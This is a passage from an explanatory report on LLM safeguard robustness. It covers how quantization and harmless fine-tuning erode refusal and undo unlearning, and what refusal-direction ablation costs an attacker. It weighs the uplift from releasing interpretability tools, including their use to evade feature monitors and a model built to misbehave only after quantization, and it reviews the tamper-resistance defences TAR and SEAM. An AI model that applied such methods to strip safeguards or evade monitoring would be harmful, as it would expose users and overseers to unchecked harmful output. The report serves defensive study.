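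Two copies of one model at the same precision can thus behave differently, which may explain why the studies disagree. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 23 percentage points after AWQ and 21 points after GPTQ, another popular 4-bit method. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made it slightly less compliant. The two studies used different requests, and probably different copies.

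Kadadekar reports the largest losses covered here. In seven of 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while scores for text quality held steady or improved. The model with 1 billion parameters lost more than 60 points with either method, compared with 12 to 16 for Mistral 7B, so the worst losses occurred in a model with little knowledge. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for running models on ordinary computers, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models and had no significant effect in Kaya's two.

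English-only tests can miss a loss of safety in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that quantizing Qwen2.5 7B with GPTQ left its share of safe replies at 87% in English but lowered it from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. Nonsensical replies didn't count as safe, so lost fluency may explain part of the decline.

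None of these refusal tests used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. It is unknown how quantization affects refusal in the very large open-weight models, which people have the strongest reason to quantize.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. Rounding a model's weights threatens unlearning more directly than it threatens refusal, because the unlearned model differs only slightly from the original, and the knowledge returns if rounding erases that difference.

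Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Methods designed to protect the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision. Quantizing to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. To avoid harming the model, these methods change its weights very little, so rounding to 4 bits gives the original and unlearned models nearly the same weights.

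One test scored how closely a model could reproduce passages from the novels. The original model scored 99.8. One unlearning method lowered this to 13.0, but quantizing the model to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. A comparison model that had never been trained on the novels scored 14.3 before quantization and 13.6 after. Quantization can restore only what later training has hidden, so it can't help an attacker recover material that the developer kept out of the training data.

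Later unlearning methods hold up better under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose effect on hazardous knowledge lasted at both 8 and 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the change in a small set of added weights, which makes the change large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weight values at which small changes, such as rounding errors, do little to restore the forgotten material.

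However, making unlearning more robust can damage a model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' remedy makes larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Combined with one unlearning method, it reduced the score on a test of factual questions from 6.7 to zero. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still found that unlearning was generally weaker at 4 bits than at 8. A developer that relies on unlearning therefore has to test it at the precision people will use.

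### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on school mathematics. The training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −average of log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines harmless fine-tuning as training of this kind on examples that contain neither harmful material nor refusals. Nothing in L then rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

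*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples had a larger effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research that found a similar result for Llama 2 7B. It also cites evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting reduce safety the most, so a company can't prevent the loss just by screening its data for dangerous subjects.

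There are at least two proposed explanations for why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal, and both could be partly right. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, are involved in both refusal and making things up. Fine-tuning reduces the activity of these heads to improve performance on the new task, which weakens refusal too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* instead argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. If the rest of the safeguard is intact, this would also explain why refusal is fairly easy to restore.

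Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards more than the quantization that accompanies it. They trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary conversations with QLoRA, which combines low-rank adaptation with quantization. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% in the original model to 41.7% at 8 bits and 42.3% at 4 bits. Since going from 8 bits to 4 made almost no difference, the training probably caused most of the increase, though they didn't test this at full precision. A method that adjusted all the weights raised the share less, to 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits.

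### Whether an attacker could rely on either

Quantization is a poor way to remove refusals on purpose, because the attacker can't predict whether a given copy will refuse less, the same or more. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, linguists rated 37% of the replies from an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit copy and 13.5% for the 2-bit copy on the same questions. An attacker could collect many quantized copies and keep the one that refuses least, but abliteration takes minutes and works more often.

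Fine-tuning on harmless examples lowers refusal more consistently, and TamperBench includes it among its attacks. But someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its safeguards can choose the training examples. Harmful examples work better, so that person has little reason to use harmless ones.

Unlearning is the exception. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on it, because the attacker needs no special prompts or further training. Someone who quantized a poorly unlearned model just to save memory could recover dangerous knowledge without knowing that anyone had tried to remove it. A publisher can also prepare a model so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after a user quantizes it.

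When a model accidentally becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, the people most at risk are those who want the safeguards to work, such as a school that runs a 4-bit model on its laptops. They may rely on safety tests of the original model that no longer apply to the version they use.

### What developers can test

Kaya's main advice is to compare each quantized copy with its original on the same requests. A single reply is weak evidence of how quantization affected a model, because a tiny disturbance early in a reply can alter everything after it. The overall rates of the 8-bit copies didn't change significantly, but these copies still received a different verdict from their originals on 3% to 10% of requests.

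Let b be the number of requests that only the copy answers, c the number that only the original answers, and n the total number of requests. Then

change in compliance rate = (b − c)/n

with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±2 × √(b + c)/n. For the 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, b was 13, c was 54 and n was 400. The compliance rate therefore fell by 10.3 points, give or take about 4. With 100 requests and the same proportions, the margin would be about 8 points, and a developer could easily miss a loss of 5.

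Simpler checks are not a safe substitute for testing refusals directly. All nine copies in which Kadadekar found hidden losses would have passed checks of text quality. Seven of them were made with AWQ or GPTQ, and two were in 2-bit or 3-bit formats. When Kaya halved Llama's rounding errors, the model's predictions of ordinary text barely changed, yet its compliance rate moved by 5.8 points. Checking the refusal direction inside the model isn't reliable either. In Kadadekar's quantized copies, that direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals.

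Kadadekar had more success with a score that tracks changes in how a model words its refusals. The score flagged all ten copies with a hidden or nearly hidden loss and rated 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk. But Kadadekar calibrated the score on those same copies, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Testers also have to notice when a copy is broken. Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma 7B with a method that didn't suit it, and the resulting model gave only invalid or irrelevant replies. Automatic judges still scored its attack success rate at 100% on two tests.

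### What developers can repair

Where memory allows, the simplest remedy is to use 8 bits instead of 4. Kaya found no significant change in refusal at 8 bits after correcting for the number of tests, but Chen and colleagues found losses in Llama 2 and Gemma at that precision, so 8-bit copies are also worth testing.

Chen and colleagues also repaired quantized models. Their method gives the same prompts to the original and the quantized copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's replies, updating only the weights that matter most for safety. For the Llama 2 model that had been trained on ordinary conversations, updating 60% of the weights cut harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.8%. This took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $4 at $3 an hour.

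Al Hakim and colleagues prevent some of the loss by leaving the most important weights at 16 bits. In their main test they kept 60% of the weights at that precision and rounded the rest to 4 bits, which averages 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4) and takes more memory than an ordinary 8-bit copy. Keeping only 20% averages 6.4 bits, and the Llama model they tried this on still gave fewer harmful answers than the original. Some of their results are better than preserving weights should allow, possibly because the repaired model refuses more requests of all kinds. Safe replies in Arabic, for instance, rose from 32% in the original Llama to 89%.

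*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to preserve safeguards during quantization. The method makes the quantized model more like the chat model and less like the version that had only been pretrained. It takes about 26 minutes instead of 22 for a 7-billion-parameter model. It raised scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. But Kharinaev and colleagues found that the original and abliterated Llama 3.1 had the same average score on that test, 73.9%, so a good score is no evidence that a model still refuses.

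During fine-tuning, *RefusalGuard* limits changes to the internal structure that supports refusal. In its tests on school mathematics, the method preserved safety much better than ordinary low-rank adaptation and scored competitively on the mathematics. The original model's developer can't make anyone use this method, but it can try a few typical kinds of fine-tuning before release and publish how much refusal each one removes. It can also publish 4-bit copies that it has tested itself. A company that fine-tunes the model and then quantizes it still has to test the final file, because neither the developer's tests nor the company's own earlier tests cover that combination.

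## What releasing interpretability tools adds for an attacker

Some checks on an altered model look inside it, for example at its refusal direction, using methods from interpretability research, which studies what a model computes between its input and its output. The same research produced refusal-direction ablation, so anyone who publishes a new finding or tool in this field has to consider whether it will make safeguards easier to remove.

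### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal uplift is what a release adds to an attacker's ability beyond the best means already available. In money, it is

marginal uplift = cheapest cost without the release − cheapest cost with it

If the best existing method costs $100 and a new tool lowers that to $80, the uplift is $20. If the new tool costs $150 to use, the attacker stays with the old method and the uplift is zero. The uplift can't exceed the cost of the existing method, so a new tool can add little when that method is already cheap.

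*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that training one type of analysis tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of processor-hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, every thousand hours cost $3,000. Publishing such a tool saves the next researcher that money, but it saves an attacker nothing if the attacker can remove the model's refusals for $5 without it.

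A new tool may also damage the model less than older methods do, so the comparison should use the cost per useful answer. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests and the running costs are negligible. With the $100 method, half of the requests produce a useful answer, so each useful answer costs 20 cents. With the $80 tool, 80% of them do, so each costs 10 cents. The lower price accounts for 4 cents of the difference, and the higher share of useful answers accounts for the other 6.

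The same release helps some attackers more than others. If a new tool is easy to use and costs $80 to run, a specialist who can already remove a model's safeguards for $100 saves $20. Someone who can't write code, and might otherwise have to pay a specialist $4,000 for a week's work, saves $3,920. But if somebody has already published a copy of the model without its safeguards, both can download it, and the tool adds almost nothing for either of them.

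### Choosing a baseline

The idea of judging a release by what it adds owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with a reference point such as closed models or earlier technology. Under its framework, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and gathers evidence of any added risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Marginal uplift, as defined above, covers only the attacker's costs, so it is one part of such an analysis.

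Two examples from Kapoor and colleagues show why existing alternatives matter. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People had made such images with photo editors for years, but an adapted open model made this far easier for non-experts, and good defences were hard to find. The judgement about hacking is now out of date, since open-weight models can now build complete cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected such assessments to change as models improved.

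Applying the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse showed that the analysis was incomplete in six. Practice has improved little since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most organisations don't list the ways people might misuse their systems, which is the framework's first step.

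Critics accept the comparison with alternatives but worry about its cumulative effect. Suppose that removing a safeguard costs $100 and that each of ten new tools cuts the current price by 20%. The first tool has an uplift of $20 and the tenth only $2.68, so each looks more harmless than the last. Together they reduce the price to under $11. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators need to set a fixed limit on tolerable risk before they look at marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to comparing each open-weight model with the previous one, because a developer that later finds it has gone too far can't withdraw any of them.

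Another problem arises when several tools are released at about the same time. If two tools each lower the cost from $100 to $20, each publisher can truthfully say that withholding its own tool would change nothing, because the other is available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could behave recklessly in part because they expect their competitors to. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes existing safety policies that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI points out that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model and lower its own protections by mistake.

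*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the technology of about 2023 or with the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that they state which baseline they use. The publisher of an interpretability tool could report how the cost of removing safeguards with the tool compares with both the cost of today's cheapest method and the cost at a fixed date. The first comparison shows what withholding the tool would achieve, and the second shows how far the cost has fallen altogether.

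Percentages can mislead in either comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a tool might cut the cost of removing safeguards by 80%, from $5 to $1, but almost anyone planning a serious crime can already afford $5.

### A finding, an instrument and a program

People use the word "tooling" for at least three kinds of release, which help an attacker to very different degrees.

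A published finding, such as the discovery of the refusal direction, can be shared without software, and nobody can take it back once others have read it. To use it, a reader has to understand it and write or find a program that applies it.

A research instrument lets people look inside a model without telling them what they will find. The simplest are activation viewers, which record and display a model's activations as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder goes further. A single number in a token's list of activations rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers train it to minimise

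loss = (error in rebuilding the original list)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries)

The first term keeps the long list faithful to the original, the second keeps it sparse, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry in the long list is called a feature, and researchers label it by examining the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to baseball or to legal language. Google has published a collection of these autoencoders, called Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models. Some have about 131,000 features, of which about 10 are active for a typical token.

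Software that removes safeguards turns a research finding into a program that anyone can run. Its users don't need to know the finding or have interpretability tools, so it helps unskilled people more than the finding or the tools would. It also has fewer legitimate uses than either, although security researchers and people who study refusal do use it.

Interpretability tools differ widely in the skill they demand, so a rule that treated them all alike would be poorly targeted. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, says that analysing a system's weak points with interpretability methods still takes very expert people. Refusal-direction ablation no longer needs that expertise, and other methods may stop needing it too, because researchers are building AI agents that do parts of the analysis.

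### The case for restricting publication

Anyone who wants to restrict the release of interpretability tools has to show that removing a safeguard requires knowledge of the model's internals and that the tools provide it. They also have to show that other ways of removing the safeguard take more resources, and that the release helps attackers more than defenders.

Most removal methods, including fine-tuning and prompt attacks, require no knowledge of the model's internals. Refusal-direction ablation and activation steering do depend on that knowledge, but people who use ready-made ablation software don't need it themselves.

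It is harder to tell whether a release gives attackers knowledge they lack. Attacks on refusal have drawn on findings about where it sits inside a model, but withholding any one paper would probably have delayed those attacks rather than prevented them. Arditi and colleagues cite several other groups that, in 2023 and 2024, had changed how often models refuse by intervening in their internals. If another group would have made the same discovery six months later, publication gave attackers only six months of lower costs.

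Interpretability tools played only a small part in developing ablation. Arditi and colleagues used a library for inspecting activations while exploring the problem, but ran their main experiments on general-purpose software for running language models. Someone repeating the work doesn't need the inspection library, and no part of the method requires a sparse autoencoder. Taking these tools offline would therefore do little to prevent ablation.

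The claim that alternatives cost more is the weakest part of the case today. Existing methods cost from a few dollars for a mid-sized model to a reported $1,200 for GLM-5.3, and attackers can already download altered copies of many popular models. A new tool can save an attacker at most the cost of the cheapest existing option. For a newly released model, a better tool may mostly save time, because it shortens the wait for the first altered copy.

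Arditi and colleagues made this argument about their own work. They estimated that the computing needed to alter a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5, and conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar". But they judged that it didn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Their judgment was reasonable on computing costs, since fine-tuning was already cheap, but they gave less weight to what other people might build on the finding. Free software has since helped to make ablation the most common removal method on Hugging Face.

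The uplift is smaller than that popularity suggests. Without ablation, some of the same people would have downloaded fine-tuned copies instead, and others would have used prompt attacks. Nobody has measured how many would have given up. The finding probably made altered models more common and less damaged, and the software probably did more than the paper to spread them, but people could already get past the safeguards without either.

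### How much sparse autoencoders could help an attacker

An attacker might still gain from a sparse autoencoder if it offered a better way of changing a model than a simple direction does. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (a), followed the instruction (b) and read as fluent text (c). The overall score was the harmonic mean

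score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

with a score of zero if any rating was zero. A reply rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, whereas one that talks of nothing but the bridge and ignores the instruction scores zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Low-rank adaptation (a form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| Adding a simple direction | 0.239 |
| Strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

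The simple direction did better than the autoencoder and cost far less to make. Wu and colleagues calculated each direction from 144 example texts. Another model wrote these texts for less than $0.00006 each, so the examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. They argue that the autoencoders did badly because their features were poorly labeled. They made new labels from the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts, and chose the strength of the change separately for each feature. On several of the site's forums, the autoencoders then came close to the fine-tuning score but still scored lower than prompting.

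The two studies tested somewhat different things. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and labels, up to 50 at a time, so they showed that some features control a model's output well. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and tried to produce each one. An attacker's task is more like the second, because someone who wants to control refusal can't use a feature that only controls whether the model talks about baseball.

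Neither result applies directly to refusal, which people remove rather than add. But the case for autoencoders as a removal tool is even weaker. Removing a simple direction usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, so a more refined method has little room to improve on it. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that direct control of open models could bring out dangerous abilities, but say their method adds insignificant risk compared with standard fine-tuning. Although they have an interest in that conclusion, their scores support it.

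### What defenders gain

The same evidence could count against releasing interpretability tools if they are no better for defenders than for attackers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conceded that interpretability methods didn't then outperform simpler methods that ignore a model's internals. But defenders need more precision than attackers. An attacker can use a blunt change to stop the model from refusing, while a defender has to stop harmful answers without affecting harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate mixed-up concepts, which could help defenders make such precise changes.

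Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this advantage in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They used autoencoders that other researchers had published for four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to identify the features that change when a harmful request appears inside a prompt attack. Their defence shifts those features back while the model runs. They tested it against 13 kinds of prompt attack, including some they had left out of the data used to build it.

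Their safety score was 1 minus the average StrongREJECT score. They also tested knowledge, instruction-following and fluency to check for damage, and compared the safest setting of each method at each permitted loss of ability. The autoencoder defence clearly beat the same kind of steering with an ordinary direction on all four models, and preserved the models' abilities better in 11 of 12 comparisons. One defence that retrains the model reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but a user can't adjust its strength afterward.

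The defence still made the model worse at following instructions, roughly in line with the gain in safety. None of the three ability tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, and steering towards refusal has done badly on this before.

Running the defence doesn't require the autoencoder. Let h be the original activations, z the long list of features and Wz + b the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h from z. The method adds a shift, d, to the chosen features, rebuilds the activations, and then adds back whatever the autoencoder got wrong in the first place:

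new activations = W(z + d) + b + (h − Wz − b) = h + Wd

Everything cancels except Wd, a fixed list of numbers that the defender can calculate once and add to every token's activations with very little computation. Using this direction doesn't require the autoencoder, so restricting an autoencoder's release can't stop other people from using directions already found with it.

A defence of this kind mainly benefits hosts of open-weight models and companies that want to protect their own chatbots from users, because they control how the model runs. Someone with a private copy can leave the defence out, or subtract Wd to remove it if the developer has built it into the weights.

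Audits can help even when the weights are public, because they tell a developer how weak a safeguard is before release. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, used sparse autoencoders to ask whether a model that refuses a dangerous biology request also behaves internally as a refusing model should. The audit sorts features into five groups, such as refusal and hazardous content, and calculates

disagreement = 1 − cosine similarity (activity expected from the reply, activity observed)

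The disagreement score is 0 for perfect agreement and at most 2. A high score on a refusal would suggest that the safeguard is shallow. A small Gemma 2 model refused 67 of 100 openly worded requests close to hazardous subjects, but features linked to hazardous content stayed active in 39 of those refusals.

It is too early to rely on such scores. The features linked to refusal were also active in 82 of 100 harmless biology requests while the model was answering them, so they may detect biology rather than danger. In a test on a Gemma 4 model, the average disagreement was 0.249 for refusals and 0.896 for answers, with no overlap between the two groups. But the formula uses the type of reply as an input, so the groups would get different scores even if the internal activity were the same in both. The scores within each group hardly varied, which suggests that the internal activity hardly varied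 either. When DeLeeuw recalibrated the method on differently worded requests, harmless ones scored as more suspicious than hazardous ones.

DeLeeuw describes the results as preliminary. One independent researcher built the audit over a weekend, largely on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, and used a published Gemma Scope autoencoder for much of it. Without that autoencoder, a defender with so little money would have had far less to work with, while an attacker with the same graphics card already had cheaper ways to remove safeguards.

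Published interpretability tools could also help attackers evade monitoring. Barez and colleagues warn that if people learn which features a host monitors, attackers can look for requests that don't activate those features. A host could use a public autoencoder and keep its list of monitored features private. Barez and colleagues still advise developers to test their systems against attackers with full knowledge of the safeguards, and to combine several independent kinds of protection.

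### Publishing with care

Researchers have proposed ways of publishing that keep most of the scientific value but help attackers less. The simplest is to leave out details that readers don't need. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of how to interpret the parts of a model that process context, reports overall results on simple calculations and a small controlled model, but releases no harmful prompts or ready-to-use method. Leaving out such details loses little when the scientific claim is about how models work in general. It is harder when the claim is that a particular safeguard fails, because other researchers need the details to check it.

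DeLeeuw published the milder test requests but required a signed declaration of purpose for access to the most sensitive ones. The audit's licence also forbids harmful uses and gives injured parties a basis for a civil claim. These terms may deter a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but they will not deter an anonymous attacker, who can ignore them as easily as the model's own licence terms.

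DeLeeuw recommends that researchers who discover a feature that would let someone disable refusal tell the model's developer before publishing. Barez and colleagues likewise want researchers to work with developers on a fix before publishing detailed accounts of how a deployed model fails. This practice comes from ordinary software, where a company uses the delay to send its customers a fix. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Early notice can still help developers improve the next model, and it gives hosting companies time to add their own protections.

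*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons for publishing weaknesses in safeguards: sophisticated attackers probably know similar techniques, defenders need the information, and organisations can't make sensible decisions about a safeguard without knowing its limits. The first reason doesn't apply to unskilled attackers, who may learn of a technique only when somebody publishes it in usable form. It is therefore a better justification for publishing a finding than for publishing a program that applies the finding automatically.

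Barez and colleagues support careful disclosure but reject restrictions on interpretability research itself, because open publication lets others check results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, developers now know that refusal-direction ablation can defeat refusal training, and they can test for this before they release a model. If the finding had stayed private, they might still trust a safeguard that a few well-informed people knew how to remove.

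### If the other methods became expensive

Interpretability tools give an attacker little uplift because other ways to remove safeguards are already cheap. Suppose a new tool lets an attacker remove a safeguard for $80. The table shows how the tool's uplift changes with the price of the cheapest existing method.

| Cheapest existing method | Cheapest method after the release | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|
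| $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $100 | $80 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $80 | $920 |
| $100,000 | $80 | $99,920 |

An interpretability tool is harmless where removal is already cheap, but the same tool could ruin a defence that had made removal expensive. Developers are trying to create such defences, some by training models to withstand removal of the refusal direction. The more these defences succeed, the more an attacker would gain from a finding that explains how one works and where it is weak.

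The uplift can grow this much only if every cheap alternative, including prompt attacks, becomes expensive and the attacker has no comparable model to switch to. If a well-defended model costs $100,000 to alter, but an undefended one answers the same questions nearly as well for $50, a tool that defeats the defence saves most attackers little. The tool matters most when the defended model is clearly more capable than anything else they can get.

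The best time to look for such a weakness is before the developer publishes the weights. Outside researchers with early access and good tools can then report what they find while the developer can still fix the model, delay its release or withhold it.

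## Training a model to keep refusing after it is altered

Ordinary refusal training makes the released model less likely to help with harmful requests, but it doesn't limit how readily the model will help once an attacker has altered its weights. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker has the weights. To raise it, developers include altered versions of the model in the training, so that the training reduces harmful help from those versions as well as from the original.

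Developers cannot simulate every possible alteration, so they have to choose which attacks to prepare for and how much of the model's ordinary ability to give up. The defences published so far work best against attacks like the ones their designers anticipated.

### Simulating fine-tuning attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the program fine-tunes temporary copies of the model as an attacker might, for up to 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. It measures how harmful the copies have become, then changes the original weights so that the same attacks would do less harm. The objective to minimise is

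λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance between safety and ordinary ability.

For refusal, L_TR falls as the attacked copy becomes more likely to refuse rather than give a harmful answer. Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to suppress dangerous knowledge, and there L_TR falls as the attacked copy's predictions of the next word in a dangerous text become less certain. They also tried maximising the attacker's error instead, as earlier work had done. The resulting model's errors were huge during the first few steps of an attack but soon fell, so an attacker would only have had to continue the attack.

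L_retain preserves the model's ordinary abilities. It is the sum of the model's error in predicting ordinary text and the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the model TAR started from. Without this term, training could succeed by turning the weights into noise, because the model would then be useless for harmful tasks too.

Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the attacked copy requires tracing the effect back through every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. It computes the change that would improve the attacked copy and applies that change to the original.

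The table shows the results for suppressing knowledge in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests with four options, so random guessing would give about 25. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
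|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

With the best of the other methods tested, the biology score rose back to 61.3. TAR limited this recovery far better but lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points.

The results for refusal were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR training also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, even before any attack.

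Tamirisa and colleagues assume the attacker fine-tunes the model with limited computing power and does not use prompt attacks. TAR held up less consistently against low-rank adaptation and against some settings that the simulated attacks had not covered. The attacks they tested usually ran for 500 steps. If each step covers 10,000 tokens, 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^6), or 2.4 × 10^17 operations. The rented processor assumed earlier would finish in ten minutes, for 50 cents. A defence that held for 500 steps and failed at 5,000 would add only $4.50 to the attacker's computing bill, so delaying an attack does little good unless the delay is very long.

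### Making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that lets an attacker train the model but makes harmful training ruin the model's other abilities.

It relies on gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the model's error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful answers and g_ord the gradient for ordinary tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful answers, then

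change in ordinary error ≈ −η × |g_harm| × |g_ord| × cosine similarity(g_harm, g_ord)

If the two gradients are at right angles, the cosine is zero and ordinary ability doesn't change. At wider angles the cosine is negative and the ordinary error rises. Suppose that η × |g_harm| × |g_ord| is 0.02 and the cosine is −0.5. Each step then adds 0.01 to the ordinary error, and 250 steps add 2.5 if nothing else changes. Because this error is a logarithm, the probability of the right next word would fall to about a twelfth of what it was.

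SEAM trains the model to minimise

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × L_destroy

L_destroy is the cosine similarity between the gradients, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. L_unlearn raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to train for longer and the damage has more time to build up. L_refuse is the model's error in predicting a refusal to each harmful request.

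Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn. Removing L_destroy stopped harmful training from damaging the model's ordinary ability, and removing L_unlearn reduced the damage. Without L_refuse, the model's general performance was close to guessing even before any attack, which is perhaps surprising because that term contains only refusals. They suggest that L_refuse steadies the model's handling of harmful requests, while L_unlearn has the opposite effect.

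Minimising a quantity computed from gradients requires second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as each weight changes. A model with 7 billion weights would need a table of about 5 × 10^19 of them. SEAM instead calculates each gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, and uses the difference. In theory, a smaller shift gives a smaller error, but rounding makes the result inaccurate if the shift is tiny. In tests, both very small and very large shifts either harmed the model or weakened the defence. Including L_destroy roughly tripled the training time.

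SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and further training on harmless tasks worked about as well as before. The SEAM-trained model also wrongly refused 16% of safe requests, compared with 24% for the original.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a model with the SEAM defence on seven categories of harm, then attacked it with examples from other categories. Under the four strongest of five attacks, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to between 77% and 80%, while the SEAM model's was at most 1.5%. The SEAM model's general ability fell as the attacks grew stronger, reaching 26.6% under the strongest. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard the weakest attack succeeded, leaving the SEAM model with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7%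 general ability, although the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 27.1%.

Wang and colleagues also report that the ruined model is extremely hard to repair, but an attacker doesn't need to repair it because they still have the original download. A run that ends in self-destruction may cost less than a dollar for a model of this size, and the attacker can try again with different settings, so SEAM has to withstand repeated attempts. They tested several attacks adapted to the defence, but left to future work those that pursue a particular harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities. They also did not test very large models.

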